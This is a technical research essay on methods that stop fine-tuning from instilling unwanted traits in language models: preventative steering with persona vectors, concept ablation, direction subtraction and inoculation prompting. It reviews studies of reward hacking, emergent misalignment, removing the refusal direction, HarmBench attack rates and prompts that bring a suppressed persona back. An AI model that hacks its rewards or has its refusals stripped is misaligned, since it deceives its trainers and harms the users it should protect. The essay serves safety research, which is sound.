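The layers above can instead learn to ignore v. A matrix W that receives the stream outputs W(h + εv) = Wh + εWv, so if Wv is zero, neither adding nor removing the vector changes the output. This is much worse for the trainer, because if the upper layers ignore the vector completely, it no longer supplies any malice, and the data push the weights to learn the trait as in ordinary fine-tuning. If they ignore it partially, the protection weakens in proportion. An upper layer can also detect v and subtract it from the stream, but this correction disappears when the vector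 is removed.

The outer product shows why the upper layers may respond quickly. Leaving normalisation aside, the gradient for a matrix that receives the steered stream is

Σ_t δ_t(h_t + εv)ᵀ = Σ_t δ_t h_tᵀ + ε(Σ_t δ_t)vᵀ

The last term changes how the matrix responds to v, and it grows with ε. In the two-weight example with an addition of 2 at h, w₂ fell from 1 to 0.75 while w₁ fell only to 0.93. If v has a separate weight w_v, training to the same target lowers that weight to 0.72. This accounts for about 70% of the correction, and removing the vector loses all of that share, leaving the logit at 0.76. So a vector can overshoot even when most of the correction comes from the network learning to respond less to it.

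Real networks can't always produce −εv exactly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a weight matrix cannot absorb an offset that is independent of the activations, because the matrix's output varies with its input. The matrix can approximate the offset if its inputs share a large component m. Adding −εvmᵀ/‖m‖² to the matrix then produces roughly −εv at every token.

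Adapters do seem to learn approximations of this kind. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the risky option, with a rank-64 adapter in a single layer. They recorded what the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these additions lay along the same line. For risky choices, a single trained vector worked at least as well as the adapter. As Meral and colleagues note, a rank-1 adapter always adds the same direction, with a strength that depends on the input. None of these adapters had a vector to cancel, so the results show only that an adapter can produce one.

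Training can restore a behaviour without reversing the intervention that suppressed it. Glass and colleagues removed the direction for refusal from the weights of five chat models, which cut their average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned all the weights on general instruction data, of which about 0.1% were refusals. The refusal rate rose back to 61%, but training had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any model, so gradient descent had restored the behaviour through other changes to the weights. The experiment is only an analogy for a temporary persona vector, because the edit permanently changed the weights and targeted refusal.

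Preventative steering changes what the lower layers produce, as a measurement by Grant and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the heavy data with the evil vector v added at layer 20, and tracked the stream's projection onto v with the vector switched off. The projection fell from −22.8 to −30.2 and then stayed nearly constant, whereas in unprotected training it rose to −16.8. Only weights up to layer 20 can change this projection, so those layers had learned to produce a component in the direction of −v. The measurement does not rule out that the upper layers also learned to ignore part of the vector. The lower layers' compensation has limits. At steering strengths of 100 to 1,000, instead of the usual 2, the final projection was between −556 and −982, and the models produced only incoherent text.

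## Adding a direction to hidden activations

The paper that introduced preventative steering tested it on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to Anthropic, the researchers built datasets that make a model evil, sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user) or prone to hallucination. Some of these datasets look fairly innocent. A model fine-tuned on one that contains wrong answers to math questions showed all three traits.

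The researchers first tried to repair such models after training by subtracting the persona vector while the model generated text. This reversed the personality changes but lowered scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning, called preventative steering, also limited the traits, with little or no loss on MMLU. Subtraction probably lowered scores more because it disturbs every answer the finished model gives, even those unrelated to the trait. Preventative steering is turned off after training, so it can harm answers only through what the model learned.

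### Strength and side effects

Grant and colleagues tried the method at a range of strengths on their heavy evil data. Ordinary fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a mean evil score of 91.7. Adding the evil vector at layer 20 lowered the score to 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. On the medium data, a strength of 2 cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3. The vector has to point in a suitable direction. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

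Stronger steering also blocks things the trainer wants. An unprotected model trained on the copy of the data in capital letters wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals when answering new questions. Steering at a strength of 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and at 3 or more the vector blocked the capitals along with nearly all of the malice. MMLU scores can't show this problem, because a model that learned nothing from the training would keep its old score.

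The method also works much better for some traits than for others. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering only reduced hallucination from 99.3 to 86.0. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, steering at strength 3 almost eliminated talking like a pirate (95.2 to 2.5) but barely changed hallucination (99.2 to 98.5).

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* independently tests this approach on subtly harmful answers in four domains. It adds an evil vector at a strength of 5 while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then measures the share of misaligned answers on general questions and in the training domain.

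| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steered | Training domain, no steering | Training domain, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut misalignment on general questions by about 97% on average. The model still learned the narrow behaviour in full only for code, and learned much less of it for legal, medical and security advice. This is useful if the bad advice is itself unwanted, but it means the vector did not cleanly separate the narrow behaviour from the broad misalignment. Each figure comes from a single run.

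Models could still learn with the vector added. Steered models learned new meanings for arithmetic symbols about as well as unsteered ones. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the steered model scored 48.8% and the unsteered model scored 41.6%.

In reinforcement learning, however, the evil vector kept the model from improving. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reward on mathematics problems raised its accuracy from 66% to 91% without the vector. With the vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at a strength of 1 and fell to 38% at a strength of 5. An inoculation prompt did no harm. A plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning data supply the correct answers regardless of the vector, while in reinforcement learning the model has to find them itself, so a vector that spoils its attempts leaves fewer correct answers to reward.

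### New facts and harmless data

The researchers who introduced the method later tried it on a more ordinary problem. Teaching a model new facts may also teach it to state things it is unsure of, because true facts it hasn't seen and made-up ones are both unfamiliar to it. They took 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training cutoff, rewrote each as 20 question-and-answer conversations, and tested the model on a new wording of each question.

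Before training, the model answered about 6% of questions about the new facts correctly, mostly by plausible inference from older facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also increased hallucination. The researchers then looked for the strength at which each kind of steering returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model required a strength of 2 and reduced accuracy to 37%. Adding the vector during training, called preventative steering, required a strength of 1.25 and gave 79% accuracy. MMLU also fell substantially with subtraction but hardly changed with preventative steering. Preventative steering was clearly better, although accuracy was still 14 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

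They also steered during training on harmless data. One dataset contained correct medical answers. The other contained answers the model had generated itself, so training on them should hardly change its behaviour. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. With steering, evil stayed near zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. MMLU scores barely changed.

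The original model already fits the self-generated data, so the weights only need to correct for the vector. Explaining away can't account for the drop in sycophancy, because these data contain no added sycophancy to explain. The drop would be expected if the weights learn to cancel the vector and this cancellation remains after the trainer removes the vector.

An earlier, preliminary test suggests that adding a vector during training need not damage useful learning. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU after training on the correct medical answers with the evil vector added at a strength of 3, compared with 68.8 after unsteered training and 72.4 before training. Its rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering.

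### One layer or all layers

In both the fact experiment and the later tests on harmless data, the researchers steered every layer, whereas Grant and colleagues steered only one. The strengths in these experiments are therefore not comparable. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so if the trainer adds εv_ℓ after every layer, the stream at layer ℓ contains

ε(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_ℓ)

plus whatever the layers do in response. If the vectors at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, the total can be many times larger than any single addition. A trainer who wants a total shift of only εv_ℓ at each layer could add the increments ε(v_ℓ − v_{ℓ−1}) instead, again ignoring the layers' responses.

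Keeping hallucination low may require steering all layers. Hallucination remained at 86.0 when Grant and colleagues steered one layer, and at 77.3 when Tang and colleagues did so on the same model with a strength of 3. With all layers steered, the fact experiment reached the original score of about 20. A vector added at layer 20 cannot supply what the first twenty layers would contribute to the trait.

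But the training data differed as well. The fact experiment used true statements that were new to the model, while the single-layer runs used data chosen to produce hallucination, which probably made the trait harder to prevent. A fair test would vary the number of steered layers on the same data and set the steering strengths so that each run loses the same amount of useful learning.

### Removing a direction instead of adding one

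Another method from the summer of 2025 appears to do the opposite of preventative steering. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) removed directions related to misalignment from the activations during training, and this also made the model less misaligned.

The researchers looked for these directions in two ways. In the more successful one, they compared the model's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, and used principal component analysis to find the main directions of change. They then read the passages with the highest and lowest values along each direction, and selected the directions whose passages seemed to concern topics such as violence, illegal activities or secrets. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the same insecure code, removing the selected directions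 during training but not when the finished model was run.

Misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and both models still learned to write insecure code. At an equal level of insecure code, the models with directions removed were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples. Removing random directions reduced misalignment less than removing the selected ones.

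Why should taking misalignment out of the activations have a similar effect to putting it in? For a direction u of length 1, ablation replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u

and by the chain rule the gradient that reaches the layers below is

∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂h′ − (u·∂L/∂h′)u

Ablating the direction u sets the activation's component along u to zero in the forward pass, and the layers below get no gradient to change that component in the backward pass. Steering doesn't directly change the backward pass, because it only adds εv to the activation h, so the gradients with respect to h and h′ = h + εv are equal.

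Ablation's forward effect can amount to steering, because the model's usual projection on a vector may not be zero. The persona-vector researchers noticed that the original model's activations had negative projections on the evil and sycophancy vectors. In Grant and colleagues' work, for example, the projection on the evil vector started at −22.8. Setting it to zero moves the activation 22.8 units towards evil, so ablation may have worked as preventative steering.

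Casademunt, in an online discussion of this idea, reported experiments that separate the two effects. One version changed the activations but let gradients through as if the removed part were a constant. Another left the activations alone and removed only the gradient along the chosen directions. The two models gave opposite results:

| Change during training | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
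| Activations only | Nearly as good as full ablation | No reduction in misalignment |
| Gradients only | Did not work | Most of the effect of full ablation |
| Constant vector that worked | Negative of the mean projection | Positive mean projection |

The last row comes from a later test, in which Casademunt computed the mean projection onto the removed directions over the training data and added a multiple of it at every step, as in ordinary steering. Ablation subtracts the projection, so adding the negative of the mean moves activations the same way that ablation does on average. Adding the negative mean prevented misalignment in the model where changing only the activations had worked, which suggests that ablation was steering that model towards misalignment. In the other model, adding the positive mean worked, so ablation was probably steering that model away from misalignment, and the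 blocked gradient provided the protection.

This fits the idea of disguised steering for only one of the two models. The fit is not exact, since the mean projection had to be scaled up three to five times to recover nearly the full effect. Casademunt also had not directly checked whether adding these vectors to a finished model makes its answers more or less misaligned.

It is unclear why blocking the gradient was enough in only one model. Casademunt points out that training can get around the block by making later layers more sensitive to the blocked directions, or by using other directions that also carry misalignment. Perhaps the model where blocking was enough had no other direction that was easy enough to learn.

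The two methods may therefore suit different problems. Ablation keeps a model from using a concept, whichever way its activations point. kh4dien and colleagues also used it on tasks with a misleading cue in every training example, such as grammar questions in which the right pronoun always matched a gender stereotype about a profession. In some of these tasks, accuracy on examples with the cue reversed rose from near 0% to near 100%. Steering in one direction would make little sense there, because the cue can point either way. For emergent misalignment, Casademunt suggests that steering may work better, because the concept of misalignment may be so useful for fitting the data that it can't be excluded. Steering also doesn't require the trainer to know which directions training would have used, as long as the added vector produces the same behaviour.

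Riché and colleagues compared steering with ablation in nine setups and found some support for steering. On average, ablation gave a worse trade-off between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the undesired one. In three setups where a prompt could not bring out the undesired trait, steering worked well in two, while ablation did only slightly better than inoculation prompting, which was among the weakest methods. Results varied widely between setups.

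### Subtracting a direction during training

Removing a component also differs from subtracting a fixed vector, because removing it a second time changes nothing more, while each further subtraction pushes the activation further from the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this distinction to reconcile two seemingly conflicting results.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and removed a misalignment direction in a band of late layers at every training step. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code at nearly the same rate.

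In the other experiment, they updated all the weights on bad medical advice and subtracted the misalignment direction during training. The subtraction increased the share of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7B model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32B model. The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size. With random vectors of the same length, misalignment was well below the unsteered average, at 15.5–19.4% in the 7B model and 12.0% on average in the 32B model.

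The increase is the reverse of the effect of preventative steering. If the trainer subtracts εv and fitting the data still requires misalignment, the weights have to supply the required amount plus an extra εv to offset the subtraction. When the subtraction stops, the extra remains. Drake and Eberstadt also describe the increase as compensation, but they think the effect of removing a direction depends on the role misalignment plays in training. In their view, removal helps when misalignment is only a shortcut for learning a task such as insecure code, and can backfire when misalignment is part of a broader solution that fitting the data directly requires.

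That condition is hard to judge from these two experiments, because they differ in the data, the trainable weights and the operation on the activations. The sign of the added vector is the simplest explanation for the increase, and this explanation doesn't require distinguishing shortcuts from broader solutions.

### What else the vector changes

The results so far mainly measure the target trait and whether the model remains capable. Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model still refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that elicit sycophancy or hallucination while adding the matching vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3. One of their tests, HarmBench, measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

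| Data and vector | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
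| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. Coherence and MMLU scores did not reflect the change. The vector may represent something broader than making up facts. It is built by contrasting responses that invent information with responses that do not, and the latter will often be refusals to answer. The difference may therefore include a general tendency to answer rather than decline, which would also affect responses to harmful requests.

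Training on the hallucination data itself weakened refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B without steering, attack success was 72% after training on hallucination data, compared with 20% after training on sycophancy data. Much of the improvement from preventative steering may come from preventing that damage. Tang and colleagues report attack success only for fine-tuned models, so we can't tell how close the steered models came to the original ones, or conclude that steering made them safer than the originals.

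The protection was also incomplete. Steering against hallucination stopped almost all HarmBench attacks, but the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25–43% of unsafe requests from another set, XSTest.

With the sycophancy vector, the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success ended at its starting level, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, the HarmBench result became slightly worse and the XSTest result slightly better. Each data point comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, so changes of a few percentage points could be noise. The drop from 72.3% to 4.4% is much too large to dismiss as noise, particularly since the other two models also show large drops.

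Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models during generation, which brought every trait score below 6%. These models had never been trained on the trait data and started at 4–34%, not 89–100%, so the result does not show that subtraction is the stronger method. For hallucination in Llama, subtraction at a strength of 3 also reduced coherence to 40%, while preventative steering left coherence steady in every model.

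## Adding the trait to the input

Unlike adding a vector, adding a prompt doesn't require access to a model's activations, so it also works on models that a company offers only through a fine-tuning service. In October 2025, two groups introduced inoculation prompting, which puts a request for the unwanted trait in the prompt only during training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Spanish, all-capitals answers to maths questions. They wanted the model to learn only one of these two habits, although every example showed both. They tested it with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

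| System prompt during training | Answers in capitalised English | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

With a neutral prompt, the model learned both habits together. With an inoculation prompt, it mostly learned only the habit not mentioned in the prompt, so it gave a kind of answer that was not in the training data. The 75% fell to 35% when the words "Be concise" were left out of the test prompt.

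Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, studied reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Each programming problem came with one visible test, and every training answer just returned the value that test expected. The researchers trained Qwen2-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original model, even though it was trained only on hacks. The researchers suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those examples.

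The best-known result comes from Anthropic's reinforcement learning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) showed that models which learn to hack Anthropic's training environments become broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75–90% and that Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. In a smaller study at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom did not clearly reproduce the benefit. They found the highest average misalignment with a "please hack" prompt, but agreed with a commenter that low rates and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

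### Smaller errors and absorbed learning

A prompt added during training can protect a model in two ways. First, it can explain away the unwanted answers by making them likely, so the training error is small. Second, any fixed text, whatever its subject, gives the network an extra input that is active on every training example. Some of the learning attaches to this input and has no effect once the trainer removes the text.

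A model with two weights separates these effects. Let the logit for a malicious answer be

z = w·x + u·c

where x is the ordinary question, c is the cue, and w and u are their weights. Both x and w start at 1. As before, 90% of the training answers are malicious, so training stops at a logit of 2.20. The gradients are

∂L/∂w = (p − 0.9)·x  and  ∂L/∂u = (p − 0.9)·c

The two weights share the same error, so their changes stay in the ratio x to c. If z₀ is the training logit at the start, the total change in w is

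Δw = (2.20 − z₀) · x/(x² + c²)

| Cue during training | Starting u | c | Training logit at the start | Change in w | Change in u | Test logit without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Irrelevant, twice as strong | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1.24 |
| Eliciting | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

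The irrelevant cue leaves the starting error unchanged but accounts for half of the learning, or 80% if it is twice as strong. The eliciting cue also accounts for half, but there is little to learn because this cue cuts the starting error from 0.169 to 0.019.

The salience of a cue is its strength relative to the other features the model reads, here c relative to x. It affects the share of the learning that goes to the cue, which is c²/(x² + c²) with plain gradient descent. The share also depends on the optimiser. Adam would move both weights equally in this example, so the test logit for the stronger cue would be 1.40 instead of 1.24.

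Only the smaller error is specific to the trait the prompt elicits. Suppose usefulness has its own pair of weights, with the same numbers. A prompt that asks for malice doesn't elicit usefulness, so it acts as an irrelevant cue, and the test logit for usefulness ends at 1.60 instead of 2.20. A trainer therefore wants a prompt that strongly elicits the unwanted trait but has low salience.

Wichers and colleagues arrive at a similar formula from the other direction. They write the change in a trait, measured without the prompt, as

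change = k · (T* − T_prompt)

where T* is the level of the trait that training rewards, T_prompt is the level that the prompt elicits before training, and k is the fraction of the learned change that remains without the prompt. In the two-weight model, k is x²/(x² + c²), or one minus the cue's share of the learning.

### Tests of elicitation and salience

The formula predicts that prompts that elicit more of the unwanted trait protect better. In four experiments, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the trait and how well it protected against it. The experiments covered reward hacking, agreement with users' wrong answers to maths problems, hostile replies on Reddit, and restaurant reviews where a mention of ambiance predicted a high rating.

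However, how strongly a prompt elicited the trait before training was an imperfect predictor of how well it protected the model. Three of the prompts in the maths experiment elicited a lot of agreement but protected poorly, and changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made a prompt much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also note that some prompts protected the Qwen2 base model even though they had not made it hack before training. A smaller starting error can't explain that, and neither can salience alone, because unrelated instructions did much worse on the same model. Perhaps the model learned to follow the relevant instruction early in training, and the instruction then produced the hack.

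Tan and colleagues changed what a prompt elicits without changing its words. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German under the prompt "You are Alice." and Spanish under "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob if the prompt in this second stage was "You are Alice.", but switched to German if it was "You are a helpful assistant." When the researchers skipped the first stage, training with "You are Alice." did not keep German from spreading to Bob, although in that case Bob had never learned Spanish. The Alice prompt seems to have prevented the spread only after the model had learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment with capital letters had a weaker effect.

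The effect of a prompt isn't always obvious from its meaning. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model told to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. A prompt about hating owls prevented the rise, but one about loving birds did not. They suggest that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl" itself.

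Salience has had less direct testing. Wichers and colleagues estimated k by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on answers with two added qualities, such as playfulness and brevity, and scoring eight traits with and without the training prompt. Across 32 combinations, k was usually close to 1, so little of the learning depended on the prompt. But the training and test prompts differed by only one word ("Write a brief response" and "Write a response"), which gave the model little to use as a cue.

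These experiments also show that a prompt can block a wanted trait without absorbing much learning. Inoculating against brevity left playfulness almost intact, but inoculating against playfulness kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and so the prompt elicited both. The same problem of correlated concepts affects the general argument for treating all sites alike.

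Shortcut learning involves a related competition between features. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on data in which a superficial attribute, such as the background, usually went with the correct label. The classifier relied on this attribute for roughly the first 60 of 500 passes through the data. It then fitted the exceptions, but still did badly on new images that broke the pattern. To reduce this reliance, the researchers gave the classifier a ready-made vector for the attribute during training and replaced it with zeros at test time. With this change, the classifier learned more from the objects themselves.

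This supports the idea that a supplied feature can reduce how much other weights learn, but it doesn't test salience as defined here, because the comparison doesn't vary the shortcut's strength. A shortcut also differs between images and helps predict their labels, whereas a fixed prompt is identical in every example, so it predicts nothing within the training data and attracts learning only because it is always active. A direct test would fine-tune a language model with irrelevant prompts of increasing prominence and measure how much of each trait remains without them. In preliminary runs by Wichers and colleagues, an inoculation prompt reduced the model's useful abilities less when it was in the user's message than in the system message, so a cue's position may affect its salience.

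### The dispute over conditionalization

If a model ties much of what it learns to a cue, some of the apparent success of inoculation prompting may come from changing the prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They call a trait conditionalized on a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows the trait much more strongly in prompts with that pattern than in varied prompts without it.

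They repeated or adapted seven experiments from the two original papers and added two kinds of prompt. Irrelevant prompts stated a fact such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" or gave the model an unrelated persona, such as a perfume designer in New York. Rephrased prompts kept the meaning of the inoculation prompt but varied its wording, usually in thousands of ways. The table gives their own rating of the evidence for each effect.

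| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppressed a trait | Inoculation prompts also suppressed the wanted trait | Rephrasing brought back some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capital letters | None (opposite effect) | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
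| Harmless reward hacks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Hacked programming tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Hostile Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

When the training data contains bad advice, insecure code or reward hacks, the "wanted" trait is that narrow behaviour and the unwanted trait is emergent misalignment.

The two-weight model can help interpret the results for rephrasing. Suppose a trainer uses ten equally common wordings, each with its own weight and nothing else in common. Each of these weights then changes only a tenth as much as w. The test logit rises from 1.60 to 2.09 for usefulness, which the prompt doesn't elicit, but only from 1.10 to 1.18 for malice, which it does. Rephrasing should therefore restore the wanted trait while increasing the unwanted one only slightly.

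Riché and Warncke found this for pairs of styles. In most other experiments, however, rephrasing brought back much of the unwanted trait as well, and for insecure code it removed the protection altogether. One explanation is that the fixed prompt worked mainly by absorbing learning. Another, from Riché and Warncke, is that inoculation may depend on the model quickly learning to link the unwanted trait to the prompt, which thousands of different wordings could slow down. If so, the effect of rephrasing doesn't measure salience alone.

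Some prompts also suppress learning in general. If a prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, such as harmful medical advice, the model fits the data from the start and learns almost nothing. Riché and Warncke warn that this can look like successful inoculation because the unwanted trait stays low. But the wanted trait does too, so a trainer has to measure both.

Other results suggest that irrelevant cues don't play a large role. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working inoculation prompt but didn't mention errors in the code. Neither this prompt nor a meaningless trigger string protected the model against emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues tried four unrelated instructions in their programming experiment, including one not to write in C#, and all did much worse than requests to hack. In Riché and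 Warncke's own experiment with capitalised Spanish, irrelevant prompts made both habits carry over more strongly to new questions. Grant and colleagues later used prompts for other traits as controls when they compared prompting with steering.

These findings are compatible if salience depends on the model and the data. Riché and Warncke used smaller models than GPT-4.1, and in their experiment with pairs of styles, irrelevant prompts suppressed more as the training set grew. That experiment had about 10,000 examples, while Wichers and colleagues found k close to 1 with fewer than 1,700. With capitalised Spanish, though, the size of the training set made no clear difference. Each of Riché and Warncke's data points also comes from a single training run, so small differences between prompts may be noise. They don't claim that conditionalization explains the whole effect, and they think inoculation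 mainly targets the unwanted trait when it works well.

An experiment on inoculation prompting needs a baseline trained with an irrelevant fixed prompt. If the baseline is trained with no prompt, or with the prompt later used for testing, the comparison mixes the effect of eliciting the trait with the effect of removing a cue.

### Restoring the training prompt

In every row of the two-weight table, the logit returns to 2.20 when the cue is added back. The model has learned to fit its training data, but only when the cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way.

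In one experiment, researchers used a dataset in which 90 answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's biography and about 3,000 others were harmless. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question had the same formatting as those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of them gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With the prompt restored, the rate in those seven was close to 100%.

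Other prompts also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" elicited it in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", had a substantial effect. The models seem to have linked the persona to words and phrasing that these prompts share, and not only to the meaning of the instruction. This fits the earlier finding that prompts elicit a suppressed behaviour best when they nearly recreate the model's internal state during training. But a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

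A restored prompt can also cause misbehaviour that has nothing to do with training. In the two-weight model, the eliciting cue already gives the untrained model a logit of 2.00, and training adds only 0.20. With the irrelevant cue, training raises the logit from 1.00 to 2.20. Any test of re-elicitation therefore has to run the untrained model under the same prompt as well.

Dubiński and colleagues included this control in an experiment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." and then tested it with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The trained models gave misaligned answers under several of these prompts, while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not. The trained models must have learned this behaviour, since the test prompts didn't request it.

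The two-weight model also predicts that an inoculated model should misbehave no more than an ordinary fine-tuned one when both receive an eliciting prompt, with logits of 2.20 and 3.20 respectively. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation made two of six models more likely to obey a request for the unwanted behaviour. Most of the others showed no significant difference, and the model trained on Reddit replies became less hostile when asked to be mean. Real training can evidently strengthen a model's response to a prompt in ways that a sum of two terms doesn't capture.

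If a smaller error means the model learns less of the trait, restoring the training prompt should also bring back less of it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained GPT-4.1 either on its own answers, written under the inoculation prompt and therefore likely under that prompt, or on answers from Qwen3-32B. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the model would still have something to learn. When the training prompt was restored, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer caused any misalignment in the model trained on its own answers. In two other models, misalignment under such prompts increased as the training data became less likely under the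 model.

Reasoning also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's answers and the reasoning behind them, misalignment under the restored prompt was 3.1%. It was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers, and 18.4% when Qwen had written its answers without reasoning. The reasoning often includes an explanation that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may act as a longer inoculation prompt tailored to each example.

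Both results may help explain Anthropic's success with reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons first and then writes its own answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of finished episodes to permit hacking and fine-tuned on those episodes, but this did not prevent misalignment. The 75–90% reduction comes from tests without the training prompt, so it doesn't show how much misalignment the prompt could bring back.

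### How a prompt's effect varies by token and layer

A prompt also differs from a steering vector in what it does inside the network. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this by running the same response through a model twice, once with a prompt asking for a trait and once without. The difference between the two activations at layer ℓ and token t is the prompt's effect there:

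Δ_{ℓ,t} = h_{ℓ,t}(with prompt) − h_{ℓ,t}(without prompt)

A constant vector at that layer could reproduce this only if Δ had the same direction and length at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a prompt asking for flattery, Δ at layer 16 was large at some tokens and very small at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar patterns with other traits and models.

They then trained replacements for the prompt, each of which adds a vector at a single layer. One version added the same amount at every token, while the other calculated the amount from each token's activation. The table shows the average score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with each method's strength set to keep coherence at 80 out of 100.

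| Model | Difference of means, constant strength | Trained vector, constant strength | Trained vector, strength set for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.3 |

The difference of means is the usual way to compute a persona vector. Much of the gap in the two Llama models came from the choice of direction, but varying the strength by token helped in all three models.

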